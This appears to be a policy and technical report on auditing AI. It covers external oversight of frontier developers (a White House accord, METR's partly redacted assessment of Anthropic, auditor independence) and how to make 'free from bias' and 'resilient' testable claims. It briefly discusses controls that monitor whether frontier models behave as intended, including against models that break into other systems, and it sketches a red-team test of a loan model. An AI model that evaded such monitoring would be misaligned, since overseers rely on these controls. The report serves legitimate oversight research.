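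Whoever has the assurance role tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate. The Code lets an internal audit team do this, with outside assurance where appropriate. It also expects independent outsiders to evaluate the model. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one the provider has already shown to be safe, and when the provider searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A developer could therefore follow the Code without hiring any outsider to examine how it makes safety decisions.

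#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for an outsider to examine a company's controls. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now listed as SpaceX.

Mascellino describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

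*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the companies later agreed on. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.

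The Accord gives these auditors very little to audit against. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino describes it as listing subjects for the controls to cover, such as cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a level of assurance for any of them.

Suppose a company has one employee read 20 of each week's security alerts as a control. An auditor could confirm that the employee read them, but whether 20 is enough would depend on the company's own standard, which isn't due until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

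The six companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord is voluntary for now, though Trump called it morally binding. It leaves open whether to turn its measures into law later.

Brundage's group found few substantive safety standards in existing laws, which generally require developers to have a safety and security policy but don't always specify what it must achieve.

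### Company secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public, since details of a safeguard could help someone break it and details of training could help a competitor. Brundage's group replies that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair.

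Even a cooperative company can prevent an outside assessor from publishing important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on the redacted material. When the Commons committee asked about the redactions, White replied that Anthropic couldn't give it the missing information because that could help other developers move faster, but accepted in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

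Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and METR published a disagreement with Anthropic.

Financial auditors don't publish all their evidence, but a regulator can inspect their work. Frontier AI auditing has no equivalent yet. At AAL-3, the proposed oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. This would help the public more than a slightly longer list of a company's redactions.

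### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that developed the model. Few organisations could supply such a team, and six companies with the same deadline are now looking for auditors. Brundage's group suggests that a lead auditor could assemble specialists from several organisations. It also wants an accreditation scheme with several grades, and extra training for academics, including graduate students. None of this will be ready by 31 December. The group also warns that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners.

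Many experts on frontier models also own shares in the companies that build them. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. This compromise is meant to avoid excluding too many qualified people.

Payment from a developer creates a conflict of interest even for auditors who own no shares in it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

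Brundage's group accepts that banning payment for favourable results isn't enough, because an auditor may still want more work from the same client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. The group thinks the limit might have to be higher for AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers. It wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, and it would not let developers pay for AAL-3 audits at all. By that rule, Accenture couldn't give an AAL-3 opinion under its current arrangement, however thorough its work.

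Auditors could also become too friendly with the people they assess. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, and Chiodo pictures auditors with a badge and a desk who join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it difficult to criticise them. But he also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so a proper audit carries some of this risk. The proposal includes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which wouldn't prevent friendships at work, though rotating the evaluators might.

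### Opinions before agreed criteria

Brundage's group concedes that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise acknowledges that no standards exist for what the company's evaluators should see or how they should report. An auditor following ISAE 3000 would have to refuse an engagement that lacked suitable criteria.

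Brundage's group proposes starting with what exists, such as laws, international standards and a company's own commitments, and having experts fill the gaps. Auditors would write down their questions and pass marks before testing. Because a rigid list of requirements could become outdated or invite gaming, the group would rather set lasting goals, let auditors choose their methods, and have an oversight body check the quality of the audits.

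Even without an industry-wide pass mark, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its release procedure or reported its test results correctly. It is much harder to conclude that a company's risk is low. METR and Anthropic agreed that it was for the July models but disagreed about the early warning threshold, even though METR had an unusual amount of internal data.

If auditors applied different thresholds at different companies, their verdicts would be as hard to compare as those in the Digital Services Act audits. For now, auditors would do better to report on specific claims than to give a verdict on a whole company. The minimum standards due in January may do little to change this, because they are internal and each of the six companies could write its own.

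## Whether "free from bias" can be made an audit test

"Free from bias" can't be an audit test as it stands, because statisticians have precisely defined several measures of bias, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another. Auditors can test a narrower claim once somebody has chosen a metric, the groups to compare, the data and a tolerance.

Each choice can change the audit result. Suppose again that the vendor's credit model approves 62 percent of men and 57 percent of women. The gap is five percentage points, and the ratio is 0.92. If a stricter lender used the model to approve 12 percent of men and 7 percent of women, the gap would still be five points, but the ratio would be 0.58. Both lenders would pass a test that allows a gap of five points. Only the more generous lender would pass under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law under which a ratio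 below 0.8 calls for investigation.

The choice of data also affects the result. Suppose the more generous lender had 1,000 applicants of each sex, and that 20 men and 60 women withdrew before it decided. The rates above count them as refusals. Leaving them out raises the approval rates to 63.3 percent for men and 60.6 percent for women, which cuts the gap almost in half. However the lender counts them, comparing men with women can't show whether the model treats older applicants or recent immigrants differently.

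### Four measures of bias

The simplest measure compares how often each group gets the outcome it wants:

*Selection-rate ratio = a group's approval rate ÷ the approval rate of the group with the highest rate*

A ratio of 1 means the lender approves men and women at equal rates. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, calls this demographic parity. The lender can calculate the ratio from its own decisions without waiting to see who repays. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the lender approved the people most likely to repay, so a lender that chose men carefully and women by lottery could still have a ratio of 1.

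Error rates deal with that. Here a "positive" is a prediction of default, so the lender refuses the applicant:

*False positive rate (FPR) = repayers refused ÷ all repayers*

*False negative rate (FNR) = defaulters approved ÷ all defaulters*

A model has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. The false positive rate matters to applicants who would repay, because it is their chance of being refused. The lender has to estimate this rate from past loans, which leave out everyone it refused. The loan records may also be skewed. If staff gave men longer than women to catch up on missed payments before recording a default, the test would still use those records as the true outcomes.

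Calibration asks whether a predicted risk means the same thing for everyone:

*Share who default among applicants in group g with predicted risk s = s, for every g and s*

A calibrated model can still be very crude. Suppose 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B default, and a model assigns each person their group's default rate. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a lender with a cut-off of 30 percent would refuse everyone in group B.

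The gender swap from the lender's first test is a counterfactual test:

*Flip rate = decisions that change when only the group field changes ÷ applications tested*

The flip rate misses proxies such as a first name, and it does not show the direction of the changes. Twelve flips in a thousand could be six in each direction, which would leave approval rates unchanged, or twelve women refused who would have been approved as men.

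Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* that no single common metric is enough, because bias enters models in different ways in different contexts. Requiring a model to pass all four tests would not solve this, because passing all four is often impossible.

### Why a model can't pass every test

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and showed that several fairness criteria can't all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. The same arithmetic applies to loans:

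*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

In this formula, p is the share of a group's applicants who would default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. FPR and FNR are the error rates defined above. All four are measured within the same group.

The formula follows from counting applicants. The defaulters the model correctly refuses make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of all applicants. For each of them, the model also refuses an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV repayers. Dividing the refused repayers by all repayers, who make up a share 1 − p of applicants, gives the false positive rate.

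Now suppose the credit model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, with 1,000 applicants in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Defaulters refused | 140 | 280 |
| Repayers refused | 60 | 120 |
| Share of refusals that were correct (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of defaulters approved (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of repayers refused (FPR) | 7.5% | 20% |
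| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |

The lender's refusals are equally reliable in both groups, but among applicants who would have repaid, it was almost three times as likely to refuse those in group B as those in group A. The model also fails the four-fifths rule, because its selection-rate ratio is 0.75.

The lender can fix one of these figures by making another worse. If it approved 250 of group B's 400 refused applicants at random, it would refuse only 45 repayers and lower the group's false positive rate to 7.5 percent, with the PPV unchanged. But it would then approve 74 percent of group B's defaulters instead of 30 percent. This policy would also fail a counterfactual test, because changing a refused applicant's group would change their chance of being approved.

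A model that better recognised group B's repayers might refuse 280 defaulters and only 45 repayers in that group. Both error rates would then match group A's, and the selection-rate ratio would rise to 0.84. Yet 86 percent of group B's refusals would be correct, against 70 percent of group A's, so the improvement would cause the model to fail a test that required equal PPVs.

The conflict disappears only if the groups default at the same rate or the model never refuses someone who would repay, but it is smaller when the default rates are closer. If the default rates were 20 and 22 percent instead of 20 and 40, the false positive rates would be 7.5 and 8.5 percent, and a tolerance of two percentage points would cover the difference. A standard can therefore require several metrics at once, provided its drafters check that a real model could meet all the limits together.

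### Passing or failing by chance

Two auditors can reach different verdicts on the same model, even when they use the same metric and limit, because they see different applicants. Suppose that in one month the lender approved 22 of 40 applicants from a small ethnic group and 260 of 400 from the largest group. The approval rates are 55 and 65 percent, and their ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the model had refused two more of the 40, the ratio would have been 0.77 and the model would have failed.

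The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval. If the lender approved *a* of *n* applicants in the small group and *b* of *m* in the large one, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately:

*SE = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)*

The interval runs from the ratio × e^(−1.96 × SE) to the ratio × e^(1.96 × SE). With the month's figures, SE is √(1/22 − 1/40 + 1/260 − 1/400), or about 0.148, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.13. A ratio of 0.63 would suggest serious discrimination against the small group, and 1.13 a slight preference for it.

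| Small group | Large group | Ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 40 approved | 260 of 400 approved | 0.85 | 0.63 to 1.13 |
| 220 of 400 approved | 2,600 of 4,000 approved | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| 2,200 of 4,000 approved | 26,000 of 40,000 approved | 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.87 |

If the model's true approval rates were 55 and 65 percent, samples of 40 from the small group would still fall below the four-fifths line about three times in ten. Getting the whole confidence interval above 0.8 would take about 1,100 applicants from the small group and ten times as many from the large one.

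A standard also has to specify whether an uncertain result counts as a pass or a fail. Suppose a model passes only if the whole interval is above 0.8. With 40 applicants in the smaller group, a model that approved both groups at exactly 65 percent would fail, because the interval would start at 0.79. If instead a model fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, the lender could approve just 14 of the 40, just over half the large group's rate, and still pass. Neither rule works for a group this small, and an honest auditor would report that the data can't settle the question.

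### What the bias standards prescribe

The international committee's basic text is ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021). As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. Its chapter on assessment covers demographic parity and several ways of comparing error rates. In *Operationalising AI bias standards*, Smith (2023) counts 23 types of bias that the report defines. An auditor could use the report to check that the lender calculates "equalized odds", the report's term for equal error rates, in the usual way.

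ISO/IEC TS 12791 builds on that report and does set requirements. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) has a fairly demanding test procedure. The organisation must:

- set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, justify them, and express any limits on outputs as numbers;
- test the training data, the model and the whole system, using test data that are representative and separate from the training data;
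- compare how correct the outputs are across groups, including groups at risk of unwanted bias, and explain its choice of metrics;
- try extreme inputs for each at-risk group;
- tell the relevant stakeholders if the system is less correct for some groups, and explain why.

Applying this to the worked example would expose a real difference. The model makes the right decision for 88 percent of group A and 76 percent of group B, and the lender would have to explain the 12-point gap. But the lender could set a tolerance of 15 points in advance, and explain that repayment is harder to predict in group B. The draft suggests that organisations can set a maximum false positive or false negative rate, but it gives no figure for either and no minimum sample size. Its emphasis on correctness also encourages users to use error rates, although a lender could choose demographic parity from the earlier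 report.

IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias, is also mainly about process. It covers how developers choose data for checking bias, how they define and communicate the limits of a system's intended use, and how they record these decisions. The people who apply the standard decide how much difference between groups is acceptable.

European providers are waiting for prEN 18283, a draft standard meant to support the AI Act's rules on bias in data. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafters had reviewed it at a workshop and hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. The German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), dates the English draft to November.

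The draft's most worrying feature is its scope, which covers bias in data and in models, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read literally, this means that a vendor whose specification allows a model to approve women half as often as men would have no unwanted bias to manage. Other laws would presumably prohibit such a model, and the phrase "in the context of the AI Act" may be meant to prevent this reading. Still, a definition based on the company's own specification is much less useful to an auditor than one based on how the model affects the people it rejects.

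### Local Law 144: a metric without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. The audit must be no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool (Mayuga, 2025). The law doesn't apply to lending, but it is the best evidence available of what happens when a law prescribes a bias metric.

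The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio, here called the "impact ratio", for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool that screens CVs passes 300 of 500 white men and 90 of 200 Black women, and no group has a higher selection rate than white men. The two rates are 60 and 45 percent, so the impact ratio for Black women is 0.75. The employer must publish that figure on its website but may then keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

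Some tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For those, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone tested. This makes audits easy to repeat, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 53 percent of one and 47 percent of the other score above the median. The ratio of those rates is 0.89, which looks acceptable. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that includes 13 percent of one group and 7 percent of the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.54.

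The city's rules also leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An auditor can leave out particular periods of historical data, as long as the report discloses the omission.

#### Few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023. They searched as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed.

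They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, for example because the employer gives a tool's score more weight than any other factor. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies could use the same software and only one need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or never fell under it. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

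The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

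The law gives employers a reason to behave like this. Publishing a low ratio does not break any city rule, but it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination suit could cost far more.

The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios from their published reports for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The concern about small samples is valid, but a percentage is the wrong way to address it, because 2 percent of 1,000 applicants is only 20 people, too few to draw reliable conclusions, while 2 percent of a million is 20,000, which is plenty.

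Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) ran into related difficulties as auditors, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company, Eticas, sells AI audits and built a tool to automate the ones the law requires. They say that before copying New York, other cities should reconsider the data requirements, the demographic categories and the impact ratio itself, among other things.

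#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the verdict as "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department.

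The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

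The gap between the department's count of one and the Comptroller's 17 raises doubts about whether a prescribed metric will make audits consistent, but it is weaker evidence against the metric than it looks. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and the Comptroller's findings were only potential violations.

According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises employers on these audits, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to handle complaints better and check audits more closely. Citing limited resources, it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance because it was so hard to complain.

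The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from 17 November. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. If enforcement improves, more audits should appear, but a ratio of 0.75 still wouldn't count as a fail.

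Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. They would also have the law cover any tool that scores applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and require all audits to be posted in one public repository. The wider scope and the repository seem clear improvements. A minimum would need a rule for small samples, or some employers with groups of 40 would fail by chance.

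### Language models have no single selection rate

All these measures assume that the system makes one kind of decision. A general-purpose language model might write a reference or explain a loan refusal, so an auditor can't calculate an approval rate. Researchers instead use sets of questions, pairs of prompts and comparisons of how well a model serves different people.

The draft of TS 12791 covers only classification and regression, but one sentence in it recommends several of these: benchmarks such as BBQ, prompts that differ only in a person's demographic group, and short, vague prompts such as "leader" that may bring out stereotypes.

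BBQ consists of questions about people from different groups. In half of them, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the model might read that a man and a woman both asked for a loan, and then have to say which of them was bad with money. The right answer is that it can't tell. For these questions, the benchmark calculates:

*Bias score = share of wrong answers × (2 × share of named people who fit the stereotype − 1)*

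Suppose one model answers "can't tell" 90 percent of the time and picks the stereotyped person in eight of every ten remaining cases. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. Another model never answers "can't tell" and picks the stereotyped person 53 percent of the time, which also gives a score of 0.06. A limit on the score alone would treat the two models the same, even though the first model's guesses are far more biased, so a standard would have to limit both how often a model guesses and how biased its guesses are.

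A low score wouldn't show that the model reads bank statements fairly, either. To test the lender's income reader, the auditor could take 1,000 real statements, change only the name at the top, and compare the incomes. Because a language model can give different incomes for the same statement, the auditor would also have to run each statement twice with the name unchanged. If the income changed in 3 percent of the same-name pairs and 4 percent of the different-name pairs, the name might account for the extra percentage point. But with 1,000 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

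Auditors can also compare quality of service. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) concerns chatbots that serve speakers of some dialects worse than others. A lender could test its repayments chatbot for this by asking it the same questions in several dialects and having the answers marked by people who don't know which dialect was used. An auditor could then compare the share of correct answers for each dialect, much like any other error rate.

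A bias test for a language model therefore has to be tied to a specific use. An auditor can check the income reader or the repayment chatbot, and can measure the lender's final approval rates regardless of which software contributed to them. But an auditor couldn't certify that a model is unbiased in general when thousands of companies use it for different purposes.

### The guidance an auditor would need

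A standard could start by choosing metrics to suit the type of decision. For loan approvals, it might require the selection-rate ratio and the false positive rate, and add calibration if the lender prices loans by predicted risk. It should make the lender publish all three, even if it sets a limit for only one, because a company that reports a single metric will tend to pick the one that makes it look best. The draft of TS 12791 recommends suites of metrics partly to avoid gaming.

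All of this depends on knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, devotes a section to gaps in the data needed to measure bias. Under the draft of TS 12791, the lender may keep gender out of the training data but hold it separately for testing. If applicants can decline to answer, the auditor should work out how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose the lender approved 279 of 450 men, 257 of 450 women, and 50 of 100 people who didn't state their gender. Among those who stated it, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.92. If the other 50 people approved were all men and the other 50 refused were all women, the ratio would be 0.78.

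The minimum sample size should depend on the width of the confidence interval, not on a group's share of applicants. If a group is too small, the lender could combine data from several quarters, though the model may change during that time. Lenders could also pool their data, as New York allows employers with the same software to do, but a pooled result can hide bias at one employer. Counterfactual tests are useful for small groups because the auditor can change the group field on every application in the file, so the test doesn't need many members of the group.

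An audit should report separate results for combinations of groups, such as Black women. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men and 70 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same approval rate, 60 percent, and so do white and Black applicants. Both ratios are 1, but white women and Black men are approved at only 71 percent of the rate of the other two groups. However, the more combinations an auditor tests, the more will fail by chance. If ten groups of 40 people each had a true ratio of 0.85, at least one would almost certainly have a measured ratio below 0.8. A standard should therefore specify in advance how the auditor will adjust for the number of comparisons, and should treat a surprising result in a small group as a reason to collect more data.

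Either a public authority or the lender has to set the tolerances before the test. The audit report should include the details required by the accuracy test's reporting rule, along with the dates and the number of applicants and approvals behind every ratio. Another auditor could then use the raw counts to recalculate every metric, including any that the lender would prefer not to discuss.

For the lender, a usable criterion might read: "Among completed applications in the past four quarters, each group's approval rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is also at least 80 percent. For any group with fewer than 1,100 applicants, the lender reports the ratio and interval without a verdict. No more than five decisions in 1,000 change when only the group field changes." Two auditors with the same records should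 reach the same answer. They could state in their opinion that the lender met this criterion for those four quarters, and the lender would have to stop telling investors that the model is simply "fair".

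## Whether "resilient" can be made an audit test

"Resilient" is harder to turn into an audit test than "free from bias". A lender checking its credit model for bias knows which groups of applicants to compare, but nobody can list every fault, attack and change that the model will encounter. An auditor can test how the system performs under conditions specified in advance, and can usually quantify the result. Such tests leave out conditions nobody anticipated, so no set of them can support an unqualified claim that a system is "resilient".

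### Four properties in one word

People use "resilient" for at least four properties. The statements in the last column are hypothetical, but an auditor could check each one.

| Property | What it concerns | A measurable statement for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ordinary applications | On last year's loans, the model scores the repayer above the defaulter in at least 75 percent of pairs |
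| Robustness | Inputs and conditions that vary without anyone meaning harm | When an optional field is blank, that figure falls by no more than two percentage points, and no more than 1 percent of decisions change |
| Security | People who try to make the system fail | Ten testers know the application form but can't see the model. Each has a week and 200 attempts, and none gets a loan for an invented applicant whom the lender's policy would refuse |
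| Recovery | What happens after a failure | Staff restore the last approved version within 30 minutes, lose no applications, and get the same decisions as before on 1,000 stored test cases |

A system can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. A loan model that refused every applicant would be perfectly robust, because a blank field could never change its decision, and nobody could trick it into approving a loan, but it would be useless. Tests of robustness, security and recovery therefore need an accuracy result as a baseline.

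The legal terms for these properties overlap. Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI, uses "resilient" for withstanding malicious third parties. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to relate the Act's terms to those of machine-learning research.

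Even robustness alone needs a more detailed definition. ISO/IEC documents define it as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) argues that a tester must specify both what should stay stable and which changes it should survive. It compares two studies of systems that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney-cancer detector against six kinds of deliberate image manipulation. The other trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both measured the same accuracy statistic before and after the change, but passing one test would show nothing about the risk examined in the other.

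Improving one property can also damage another. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which a common training technique made models more accurate but left some of them easier to attack. An auditor should therefore run every test on the same version of the model, so that a vendor cannot report the accuracy of one version and the security of another.

### Statistical tests, proofs and trials

The main international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, covers neural networks. Its first part, an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021), divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The series doesn't formally apply to a credit model built as a decision tree or a simple scorecard, though the methods would work on either.

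#### Statistical testing

A statistical test measures how a system performs on a sample of changed inputs. In the December 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025) has organisations begin by describing the system's domain, meaning the inputs it is for, and the disturbances it should withstand. They can then calculate either of two simple measures:

*Performance drop = performance in ordinary conditions − performance in changed conditions*

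*Failure rate = tests in which the system responds wrongly to the change ÷ all tests*

Suppose the credit model ranks 77 percent of pairs correctly on complete applications and 74.5 percent when the length of employment is missing. The drop is 2.5 points, so the model fails a test that allows a drop of at most two points.

A limit on the drop in performance can favour bad models. A model that ranked 60 percent of pairs correctly on complete applications and 59 percent on incomplete ones would pass, although it performs poorly in both conditions. A standard should set a minimum performance in changed conditions as well as a maximum drop.

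The draft requires organisations to set the threshold before the test, based on the task, the context and existing good practice, but it supplies no values. It also recommends using two of its more mathematical methods only to compare models, so neither could give an auditor a pass or fail for a single model.

The draft is stricter about coverage. Organisations must test each disturbance separately where possible, and must also test meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because the language model that reads bank statements might misread 1 percent of blurred scans and 1 percent of statements in an unfamiliar layout, but 12 percent of blurred scans in an unfamiliar layout.

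#### Formal proof

A formal method can cover every input in a defined range, including untested ones. Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes three steps: the analyst writes an exact mathematical model of the system, states the requirement mathematically, and uses software to look for a violation. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

The most common requirement is local robustness. A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if its output stays the same for every input within distance *e* of *x*:

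*f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ e*

Here *d* is whatever distance measure the analyst chooses. For an image, the requirement might be that a picture of a car still gets the label "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees.

A very simple credit model shows how a proof works. Suppose it calculates:

*Score = 560 + 2 × income − 4 × debt*

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves scores of 600 or more. An applicant with an income of £35,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 610. If each figure could be wrong by up to £1,000, the worst case lowers the score by 2 + 4 = 6 points, to 604. The lender would still approve the loan, so no combination of errors within that range can change the decision. If each figure could be wrong by up to £2,000, an income of £33,000 with debts of £7,000 is a counterexample, because it scores 598.

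This proof covers infinitely many possible errors, which no number of tests could do, but only for one applicant. Another applicant who scores 601 could lose the loan because of a much smaller error, and any model with a cut-off will have some applicants close to it. If 4 percent of applicants score within six points of 600, an auditor could prove at most that the other 96 percent would get the same decision despite £1,000 errors.

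The proof also shows only that the decision is stable. If the applicant is going to default, the model is stably wrong.

A global property has to hold for all possible inputs. "A higher income never lowers the score" holds for this model because the model multiplies income by a positive number. "The decision never changes" would not work as a global property, because the model would have to make the same decision for everyone.

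Neural networks are harder to analyse. In a common design, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 100 neurons have about 10^30 possible combinations. Software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate a range that must contain the output. If the range is so wide that it includes both "approve" and "refuse", the result is inconclusive.

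ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble scaling up, but considers them applicable to all types of neural network. For large language models, size is only part of the difficulty:

- **Distance.** Changing one digit in a salary should change the income that the model reports, while rewording the whole page around it should not. Counting changed characters or words would treat the harmless change as the larger one.
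- **Number of variants.** A 200-word statement with ten possible substitutes for each word has about 10^208 versions.
- **Output.** Two differently worded explanations of a loan refusal can mean the same thing, and analysts have no exact mathematical test for that.

The lender could still use a proof for part of its system. An auditor could prove that an error of up to £1,000 in a particular applicant's income would not change the decision, then use statistical tests to estimate how often the language model's error exceeds £1,000. This seems more realistic than trying to prove something about the language model.

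#### Empirical trials

Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The lender could run the new system alongside its old one for a month and have staff examine every case where the two disagree. It could also ask experienced loan officers for the documents that have caused them the most trouble.

These trials are the least repeatable of the three methods, because a different group of loan officers would bring different documents. They are also the most likely to reveal a fault that nobody had listed. The draft of Part 3 includes a "bottom-up" approach in which organisations collect failures from real use and work back to kinds of disturbance they had missed. The awkward statements that loan officers bring could therefore become the basis for a later statistical test.

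### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the income reader misreads a share *p* of statements, and an auditor tests *n* statements drawn independently and at random. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is only 5 percent:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true failure rate could still be higher, but then the auditor would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

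A rule that allows no failures is hard on good systems. A reader that fails once in 5,000 statements is five times better than the limit, but has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. Allowing a few failures in a longer test gives it a much better chance, without weakening the claim:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system failing once in 5,000 passes |
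|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 55 percent |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 75 percent |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 87 percent |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 93 percent |

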